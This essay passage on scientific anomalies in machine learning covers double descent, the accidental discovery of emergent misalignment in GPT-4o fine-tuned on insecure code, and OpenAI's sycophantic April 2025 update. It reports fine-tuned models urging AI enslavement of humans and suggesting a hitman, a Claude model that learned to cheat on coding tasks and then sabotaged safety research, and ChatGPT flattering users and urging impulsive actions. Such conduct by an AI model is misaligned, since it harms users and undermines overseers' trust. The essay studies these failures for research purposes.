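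But the example explains the peak better than it explains why large networks succeed. Always predicting zero, without using the data, would give an excess error of 1, so in this case no model past the threshold is worth using. A stronger signal helps, but the error is still lowest below *g* = 1. Hastie and colleagues get the lowest error past the threshold only under other assumptions. In one version, the features are noisy readings of a few hidden quantities, so each additional feature adds a little information about them. The error then keeps falling as the model grows, as it does in neural networks.

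### Sightings since 1989

Belkin and colleagues suggested that double descent "may have been historically overlooked". Loog, Viering and colleagues disagreed in a short letter, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020). F. Vallet and colleagues had shown it experimentally in 1989 by plotting error against the number of data points. A year later, Manfred Opper and colleagues proved for certain settings that the error falls with distance from the peak in error. In 1998, Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin improved a classifier at the peak by adding random features, and in 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

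Loog and colleagues do not discuss why these results drew so little notice, but Belkin and colleagues offer several reasons why most researchers would not have run into double descent. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used more flexible models almost always regularised them, which flattens the peak. People who trained neural networks usually stopped once the test error no longer improved, which has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow enough to miss if one tries only a few model sizes. Several of these habits were precautions against overfitting, so expecting a U-shaped error curve helped to keep researchers from seeing double descent.

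Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) add a reason in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. Statisticians developed much of their intuition about the U from *in-sample error*, which is the error in predicting fresh, noisy outcomes for the same training inputs. If a model fits its training data exactly, it predicts the old outcomes, noise included, so its excess in-sample error equals the variance of the noise, however many parameters it has. This measure therefore cannot show a second descent, just as Priestley's nitric oxide test in its standard proportions could hardly distinguish pure oxygen from slightly improved air.

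These reasons do not explain why other people ignored the published sightings. Loog and colleagues' letter suggests a possible answer. Nearly all the early examples involved one method, least squares with the smallest weights. Support vector machines, a rival method, showed no peak in Duin's experiments, and Vallet's group had already found that regularisation helped. A reader could reasonably regard the peak as a defect of one technique and use another. Several of the papers also appeared in physics journals, where few people who taught the U-shaped curve would have seen them. By 2018 neural networks had become the field's most successful method, so good performance past the threshold was harder to dismiss as a quirk.

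One appearance of the peak looks like a small case of retrorecognition. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) includes several graphs of neural networks that seem to show it, although the experiments were not designed to find it.

### Counting parameters differently

Curth and colleagues deny that double descent contradicts the U-shaped curve, at least outside neural networks. They re-examined the decision trees in Belkin and colleagues' experiments. A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves, and it cannot usefully have more leaves than examples. Once their tree had reached full size, Belkin and colleagues could add parameters only by averaging several trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves to a fixed number of trees lowered the error and in some cases eventually raised it again, while adding trees with a fixed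 number of leaves only lowered it. The second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

Linear regression has a similar switch, though it is harder to see. When there are more features than data points, the solution with the smallest weights is equivalent to combining the features into as many new ones as there are data points, then running ordinary regression on those. Extra features improve the combinations without increasing the number of weights the regression fits.

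Curth and colleagues therefore replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. For the methods they studied, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. They squared those weights, added them up, averaged the total over new inputs, and multiplied by the number of training examples. If a method predicts by averaging the 5 nearest of 10,000 examples, each of the 5 has a weight of 1/5, the squares add up to 1/5, and the effective number is 2,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

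In the worked example, the same definition makes the effective number equal to the error from noise multiplied by the number of data points. With 100 data points, the model with 400 parameters has an effective number of only 33, while the one with 110 parameters has 1,000. Among the models past the threshold, a higher effective number now goes with a higher error, as expected on the classical view.

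This explains well why the large model behaves like a simple one, but it is less convincing as a defence of the original expectation. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the effective number of parameters is proportional to how much the predictions vary from one training sample to another. That variation is part of the error, so the effective number is bound to follow the error fairly closely. Curth and colleagues also had to extend an older definition to new inputs before it worked, and a researcher choosing the size of a model in 2010 would probably have counted parameters in the ordinary way. They leave open whether their explanation extends to deep networks.

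### Did the field already have the answer?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that understanding deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. He thinks a model can be as flexible as one likes if it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It fits a straight line to points that lie on one, because the penalty suppresses the higher terms, but uses those terms when it has to fit pure noise. The polynomial, which nobody finds mysterious, can therefore memorise noise and still generalise from orderly data, as Zhang's networks did.

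Wilson also has a theorem. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model a weight *P*, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

*true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]*

where *n* is the number of training examples. One natural choice is to give more weight to models that compress into a shorter computer file, halving *P* for each additional bit.

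In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the Inception network takes up about 53 million bits when stored at 32 bits per parameter. With 50,000 examples, the square root is then about 19, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trained network could be compressed to about 720 bytes, the square root would be 0.2, and the true error would very probably be at most 20 percentage points above the training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed nearly so far, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits of information, which makes the square root larger than 1. So unlike VC dimension, this bound can be used to distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised noise.

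Researchers have obtained useful guarantees with refined versions of the method, though compressing a network to 720 bytes sounds hopeless. Wilson cites Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who showed in 2022, with at least 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs. Wilson traces the basic ideas to work published in 1984 and 1999.

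Wilson shows that Zhang's result did not refute all existing theory, but he does not show that anyone expected it. He names nobody who used the older bounds to predict it, and the useful bounds for neural networks that he cites date from 2017 onwards. He concludes that these frameworks "must not have been broadly known or internalized", and describes the view he opposes as quite mainstream. An observation can be an anomaly for most of a field even if an existing theory would have allowed it.

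The expectation was widely shared, but not by everyone who worked on the problem. Wilson quotes the physicist David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Those statisticians would have had less reason than readers of the standard textbook to be surprised by a large model that generalised. Whether the behaviour of large networks counted as an anomaly therefore depended partly on which tradition a researcher came from.

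### The theory in 2026

Researchers also disagree about why neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspected the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps. In linear models it always arrives at a solution with small weights, and Belkin and colleagues thought something similar probably happens in neural networks. Wilson doubts that the algorithm matters much. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted its training data, and found that such networks could generalise about as well as normally trained ones. In his view, good solutions are easy to find because they vastly outnumber the bad ones.

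In a preprint of August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that none of the appeals to simplicity has yet solved the puzzle. The classical theorem links the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one model that training selects, which may mean small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links these properties to good generalisation, and that calling them "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

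Wilson's inequality does not answer them, although it is a theorem and applies to individual models. It holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour long and complicated models. Models with short descriptions get a good guarantee only because Wilson chose to give them more weight, and the guarantee is useful only if training finds a short description that fits. Training evidently does this with photographs of ships and frogs, but the theorem does not explain why. Wilson's explanation is that real data and neural networks both tend towards patterns with short descriptions. He adds that this tendency seems to be stronger in larger networks, and calls the reason a "fascinating open question".

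## Emergent misalignment, found by accident in 2024

The U-shaped curve that large networks departed from was in textbooks, but in the next case the expectation was informal. Most researchers had assumed that a narrow lesson would change a narrow part of what a model does. In late 2024 a small team trained a chatbot to write bad computer code and found that it also gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code.

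The team taught this lesson by fine-tuning. A large language model first learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually to make the model better at one job. Because it adjusts the same network that the model uses for everything else, it may also change how the model behaves outside that job.

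In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. For instance, someone who asks for a function that copies a file gets one that also lets every user of the computer alter the copy. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also answered some ordinary questions by asserting that AIs should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology, or suggesting a hitman to a user who said they had had enough of their husband. The team used the term *emergent misalignment* for broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

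### Rates and controls

The main figures come from eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The team had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values, and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They discarded answers that scored badly on a similar test of coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 percent. But the team had selected those eight questions, and on a larger set the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was 5.9 percent, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*.

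To find out what caused the change, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on other data.

| Training examples | Possible cause it tests | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | | About 20 percent |
| Secure code for the same requests | Any fine-tuning on code | None |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for a security class | The code itself | Almost none |
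| Compliance with harmful requests | The loss of safety training | Almost none |

The most informative control uses the same code but changes the reason for writing it, so that the user asks for it for a security class. Betley and colleagues inferred that the effect depends on the intent the assistant seems to have in the examples. The model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but it did not become hostile when asked innocent questions.

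The researchers also produced the effect with training data that contained no code. They told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which made it favour numbers such as 666 and 911. Then they removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly when they worded their questions to resemble the training data. Training on sequences from a model they had told to be helpful had almost no such effect.

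### How Betley's team found it

In Jan Betley's account of the discovery, he and his colleagues were working in the autumn of 2024 on *Tell me about yourself*, a paper on whether models can describe habits they learned in fine-tuning. A model trained to prefer gambles, for example, will describe itself as bold, although the word never appears in the training data. They submitted the paper to a conference by 1 October and could have published it soon afterwards, but decided to run more experiments first. One of these, which had already failed once, was to train a model to write insecure code and see whether it could report that it did so. Betley gave this low priority and spent the first month on other things.

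When Betley finally had a working model, it could describe its habit. It rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, Quanta Magazine reports. Betley also asked how well aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself 40, much lower than the original model's ratings. The experiment was about code, and he doesn't know why he asked. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the question was in a way one more test of self-knowledge, which makes it sound less accidental.

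Betley mentioned the low rating to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist. She suggested checking the rating by asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and on one try it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

The refusal could easily have ended the investigation. Asking for a dangerous recipe is a natural test if one expects a misaligned model to help with harmful requests, but models trained on insecure code mostly refuse them. Priestley's nitric oxide test had failed in a similar way, by giving a normal reading for an unusual gas. Both experimenters went on to try something else.

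Betley later listed ways the team could have missed the effect. They could have published without the extra experiments, or spent less time on them. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak. Betley might not have asked about alignment, and Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested checking the answer. They had also chosen GPT-4o, which shows the effect much more strongly than the open models they later tried.

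They were lucky with the last question as well. In its final wording, the request for three thoughts draws a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* tries is

*1 − 0.95^n*

which is 40 percent for ten tries. Someone would need 14 tries for an even chance, and 45 for a 90 percent chance. Betley doesn't remember the wording he first used, but he is certain that he did not ask anything like a hundred times. He wondered whether other people come just as close to a discovery and miss it, as Goodspeed had with his photographic plate.

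### Which expectation failed?

The team had no theory of what to look for, as Evans told AXRP. The self-rating is a good example. A score of 40 means nothing by itself, because nobody has a theory of how a chatbot should grade its own values. It surprised Betley because the original model had graded itself much higher.

This comparison was much sharper than the field's general beliefs about fine-tuning. The original GPT-4o was still available, so the team could put the same question to both models. Röntgen could similarly switch off his coil and look at the screen again. Since the original never gave a misaligned answer to the eight questions, even a few percent of misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model would stand out once the team had collected enough answers.

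But the comparison showed only that fine-tuning had changed the model. The change was anomalous only to someone who expected that training a model on bad code would not affect which dinner guests it chose. Betley and colleagues call this "the expected result", but it was little more than a rule of thumb. Nobody had worked out how far a change should spread, or how much drift in unrelated answers would be normal.

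Evans also had an ordinary explanation ready. He told AXRP that he had been "pretty skeptical", because heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can break a model, and a broken model that answers at random will produce some nasty answers by chance. His team's controls count heavily against this explanation. The model trained on secure code had gone through nearly identical fine-tuning without becoming hostile, and the misaligned answers that the team counted were coherent. The slides for their conference talk (Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*) acknowledge that the model may lose some coherence.

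A normative expectation was also involved. Anyone would object to a chatbot that recommends a hitman, whatever they had predicted about fine-tuning, and this probably explains why the answers caught people's attention. But people already knew that chatbots sometimes give harmful answers to harmless questions, so one more case would have been just a fault to fix. These answers were an anomaly because the model had been fine-tuned only on code, and because the original model gave no such answers.

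### Asking people before they know

Once a result is public, people find it hard to say honestly whether they would have predicted it, so Evans's team asked people to predict the result without revealing that the team already had it. The people they asked did not expect it. Evans describes this "little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from the summer of 2026. He also said he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says that, to the best of the team's knowledge, nobody in the field had made such an argument.

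Historians rarely have predictions recorded before a discovery. For X-rays, Kuhn had to rely mainly on people's shock afterwards, and for the flatness problem we have only recollections. A recorded prediction stays the same after the outcome is known. If many people record one, we can also see whether others were surprised or only the discoverers, who have some interest in calling their result surprising.

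Evans did not say how many people took part in his survey or how confident they were, so we can't tell how firmly they had expected a different result. Suppose ten researchers had each estimated the chance that a model trained on insecure code would give hostile answers to more than a tenth of unrelated questions. If all ten had said 2 percent, the result would have violated a firm shared expectation. If all had said 40 percent, most would still truthfully report that they hadn't expected the result, but they would have had no firm expectation for it to violate. If half had said 1 percent and half 60 percent, the average would look like mild doubt even though the researchers were split.

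A researcher asked about a single bizarre outcome may guess that it happened, because otherwise nobody would ask. Mixing the real result with invented ones would make the real one harder to guess.

### Was it the kind of thing to expect?

Some alignment researchers say they were not surprised. They had long held that nobody understands how training generalises, and that developers should expect models to turn out in ways nobody intended. They saw a model that learns to write bad code and then praises tyrants as one more example. Others already thought of language models as simulators of the characters in their training text, so a change of character seemed natural to them. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that the work "validates an intuition" that alignment methods are highly superficial. He was still shocked that such a small dataset, which was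 not even explicitly malicious, could have this effect.

The general pessimists may well have been better calibrated. They expected a very wide spread of outcomes from fine-tuning, which was reasonable given how little anyone knew. Researchers who assumed that a narrow lesson would stay narrow expected a small spread without good grounds for it.

However, a spread that wide could not have helped anyone notice the effect. It would have fitted equally well if insecure code had made GPT-4o unusually pious, or had changed nothing outside programming. The spread also gives no reason to expect what the team found, which was a model that behaved like a very familiar type of human villain. The people who thought in terms of characters do better, because their view at least suggests what form the misbehaviour would take. But Evans's survey and the supplement's claim are about predictions of the result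 itself, not general outlooks that accommodate it afterwards.

### How much misalignment is there?

Other researchers accept the effect but think the usual method exaggerates it. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, which came out of a class project at Georgia Tech, describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary datasets, including financial questions, customer support and fiction. The standard scoring marked answers from these models as misaligned too, but when the students read the answers, many did not deserve the label. The model trained on fiction had replied to a question about scuba diving with a rambling story. Another had given dangerous advice about an electrical outlet, apparently because it lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

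The students distinguish three degrees of generalisation. A model trained on risky financial advice may give such advice when someone asks about money. It may also bring up finance when a question leaves room for it, such as "What is your wish?" Or it may become hostile to people in general, which is the only degree the students think should be called emergent. When they told the judging model what the training data contained and asked it to look only for general hostility, the rates fell, but traces remained on some kinds of question in the models trained on finance and fiction.

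Betley replied that he had checked the original scoring by hand for GPT-4o, and that it already set aside answers consisting of irrelevant code. He said that finding clear cases among the answers is enough to show that the effect exists, even if the reported rate is 15 percent when it should be 5. He agreed that an error of that size becomes crucial when someone claims that one model shows more misalignment than another.

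This is a good defence of the discovery, since answers about enslaving humans can't be explained as a coding habit learned from the training data. It gives less support to some of the team's later claims. They report that the effect is stronger in more capable models, which is partly why they chose the word "emergent", but Betley says this kind of comparison needs care. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports further problems with the standard score, which changes substantially when researchers apply a different judge or cut-off to the same answers and does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper proposes measuring the change from the original model and pairing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, so that every later study would include the kind of comparison that had caught Betley's attention.

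### Why a bad coder becomes a villain

Evans (2025) offered an early explanation in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the first paper. A helpful assistant would rarely slip a security hole into a beginner's program, but a malicious one might do so often. Training that makes such code more likely therefore also makes a malicious assistant more likely. None of the examples rewards the model for staying helpful elsewhere, so nothing in the training counters this effect.

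This explains the control with the security class, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a student who asked for it. It doesn't yet explain why the model becomes bad in general when it could become bad only at code. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows where the difficulty lies. Compare a *broad* character, malicious about everything, with a *narrow* one, malicious only about code:

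*odds of broad to narrow after training = odds before × (chance that broad writes the examples / chance that narrow does)*

Both characters would write the insecure code, so the fraction is about 1 and the examples don't favour either. If the broad character was 20 times as likely as the narrow one before the examples, it still is afterwards. Evans made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours, suggesting that the text models learn from contains plenty of generally bad characters and hardly any who are ethical about everything except writing Python code. But networks do not literally apply Bayes' rule, and Evans pointed out that they can learn very specific, almost memorised habits, so he considers the explanation incomplete.

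Some direct evidence suggests that the change is tied to a character. In their slides, Betley and colleagues report an experiment with base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained as assistants. A base model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 5.6 percent of the time when the conversation format labelled it as a second user, and 58.2 percent of the time when the format labelled it as the assistant. With secure code, both rates stayed below 3 percent.

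OpenAI researchers looked inside their models and reported in June 2025 that fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies a "misaligned persona" that the model acquired from its original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an intervention. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and a subspace is a small set of directions in which those numbers can vary. In the main experiment, removing one such subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

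### Did the explanations make it expected?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment should never have seemed so strange. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 other prompts, and measured how far each of the 822 lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

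Li and colleagues think these results are evidence against the persona explanation. When they merely instructed models to be evil, harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance. They also dispute that all misaligned models share one internal direction. The directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical and financial advice were very similar, but the direction from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even raised its rate of misaligned answers, from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

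The explanations may conflict less than this suggests. Evans describes a fine-tuned model as a mixture that sometimes answers as the old helpful assistant and sometimes as one of several bad characters. Distance from the training data could affect how often a bad character appears, while the character determines what the model says. But that would not support the idea of a single evil persona common to all such models.

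Li and colleagues show less about whether the effect was predictable than their title implies. They averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation. This removes much of the noise, so predictions for a single prompt are presumably weaker. More importantly, the distance in their main analysis depends only on the prompts. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets attach different code to the same requests, so every distance would be the same for both, yet only the insecure code made the model hostile. VC dimension had the same weakness in the experiment with random labels. The distance can indicate where misalignment will be worst if it occurs, but calculating it in 2024 would not have shown that it would occur.

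A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict new cases, and there the record is mixed. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, knew what to look for and deliberately sought the effect under more realistic conditions. They trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it became misaligned more generally, and when they used it on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. But Evans also told 80,000 Hours about a case that had come to light only in the previous couple of months. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to measure what its systems could do without safeguards. Some of these had malicious tendencies that the company had neither intended nor known about.

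## GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

Betley's team could tell that fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o because they still had the original model to question. OpenAI also had earlier versions of GPT-4o for comparison when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. It had a written rule against *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests, but no launch test for it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people so much.

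### A rule without a measurement

OpenAI announced a major revision of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* on 12 February 2025. The version of 11 April, published two weeks before the GPT-4o update, includes a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, an assistant asked for criticism should be a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The reply may praise the poem only if it also mentions the pattern.

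The rule is a normative expectation, so OpenAI couldn't tell from it how often GPT-4o broke the rule or how often the next version would.

One part of the rule is exact enough to test, namely that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester could ask factual questions twice, with and without the user's opinion attached, and count how often the facts in the answers changed. The count should be zero if the model follows the rule.

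### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its longer account of the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

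Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including replies that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

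### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring criteria include whether a response is correct, follows the Model Spec and is liked by users.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

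Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Training favours honesty with the first pair of weights and flattery with the second, although nobody has decided to reward flattery and the quality of both answers is unchanged.

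In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is plausible, but OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch.

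| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | High enough for the version to reach trials with users |
| Trials with users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between responses, and patterns of use | Favourable |
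| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly off |

The automated evaluations could have caught sycophancy only if they included questions likely to elicit flattery and marked down flattering answers. OpenAI admitted that these evaluations were not broad or deep enough. The safety evaluations mostly tested for other problems, such as helping malicious users commit crimes, and praising a well-meaning user's bad business plan is not a problem of that kind.

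The trials with users were misleading. They were A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of people who have the old one. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then judged it by the same kind of data. If people like flattery, a more flattering model gets better results. Priestley's nitric oxide test had barely distinguished his new gas from common air, whereas OpenAI's trials could detect the difference but score it as an improvement.

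Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The trials may have measured this accurately even though the most vocal users soon hated the update, because an average over many users can hide strong objections from a few. Someone in a trial also sees only their own conversations, whereas after the launch people could compare replies and discover that ChatGPT was calling everybody a genius.

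### Why "slightly off" was not enough

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

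Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves without naming it in their test results. In the reporters' narrative, the channel comes before the launch, but they give no date for it. OpenAI also had some reason to play down a warning it had overruled, and employees to remember their warning as clearer than it was.

Even on OpenAI's version, the testers seem to have recognised an anomaly, though only vaguely. They knew how GPT-4o normally talked, and OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who had internalised the Model Spec. By "off" they could have meant that the model didn't sound as it usually did or as it should, but either would have conflicted with something they expected. Some students in the playing-card experiment also felt that a card was wrong before they could say why. If the employees' account is right, the team had identified the specific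 fault.

But the testers could not say how large the departure was. Suppose OpenAI had given each version 1,000 suitable prompts and found flattery in 10 percent of the old version's answers and 20 percent of the new version's. The difference would be about six times its standard error, so chance could hardly explain it. The managers would then have had to weigh that increase against the measured gains. They had only the testers' feeling to weigh against those gains, and they launched because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

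OpenAI's decision to release the update despite testers' unease was not absurd. Testers probably dislike something about most updates, and a company that acted on every complaint would release very little. To judge how much weight the unease deserved, the managers would have needed a record of how often earlier unease had been justified. OpenAI's account does not include one.

The software developer Simon Willison took the episode as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". In this case the testers' impressions were right, but managers relied on the numbers instead. The testers' shared sense of how ChatGPT should sound was enough for them to notice the problem but not to persuade the managers. This supports the suggestion that sharing an expectation matters more for persuading colleagues than for noticing an anomaly.

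OpenAI did make one prediction about the update as a whole. It expected the change to be "fairly subtle", so it did not announce the update in advance. This prediction was wrong, but it was too vague to help anyone before the launch because it did not specify how much more flattery would count as subtle.

### The version that OpenAI restored

People outside OpenAI already knew how to test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic developed an evaluation in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces such tests to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Sharma and colleagues later studied five assistants, checking, for instance, whether they copied users' mistakes.

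Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had such tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asked what they would have shown. They might not have exposed the problem, because the obvious comparison was with the previous version, which had the same fault.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it called GG internally. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's improvements in maths, science and coding. In March, company leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for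 signs of psychological distress in conversations.

Comparing HH with GG would therefore have shown how much worse HH was, but not how bad GG already was. Someone who compares each version only with the previous one can accept a series of small declines, because none of them stands out. A written standard does not shift with each version, so a tester who counted violations of the Model Spec could have found fault with both.

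### Scores since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It published its first results that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophantic replies, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

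The fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is 64 percent, so the two methods roughly agree. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar graders scored both the training and the tests, the model may partly have learned to avoid what those graders penalize. The card has no score for HH, the April update, either, so these figures do not show how far it departed from its predecessor.

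Sycophancy scores also depend on the grader. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared the scores that two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same 5,000 responses. The scores had a correlation of 0.95, so the two models ranked the responses very similarly. But on responses designed to avoid sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of 0.046 and Claude gave 0.146. A score of 0.1 therefore means little by itself, while a difference between two models graded by the same judge means much more. The judges were worse at telling kinds of sycophancy apart. They chose the right one of five categories about 58 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

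A model may behave differently in a test than in the product. OpenAI had reduced ChatGPT's flattery in one night by changing only the system prompt. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes how to look for such differences by giving each model the same 1,000 prompts through its chat interface and through the programming interface that developers use.

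### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a more general way to compare a new model with its predecessor before launch. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply, and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write another. An automated grader then labelled the replies for disallowed content. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own last replies, so that errors in the procedure would affect both models alike.

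Two changes were unlikely to be noise. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. These differences are far too small for an expert tester to detect by chatting with a model.

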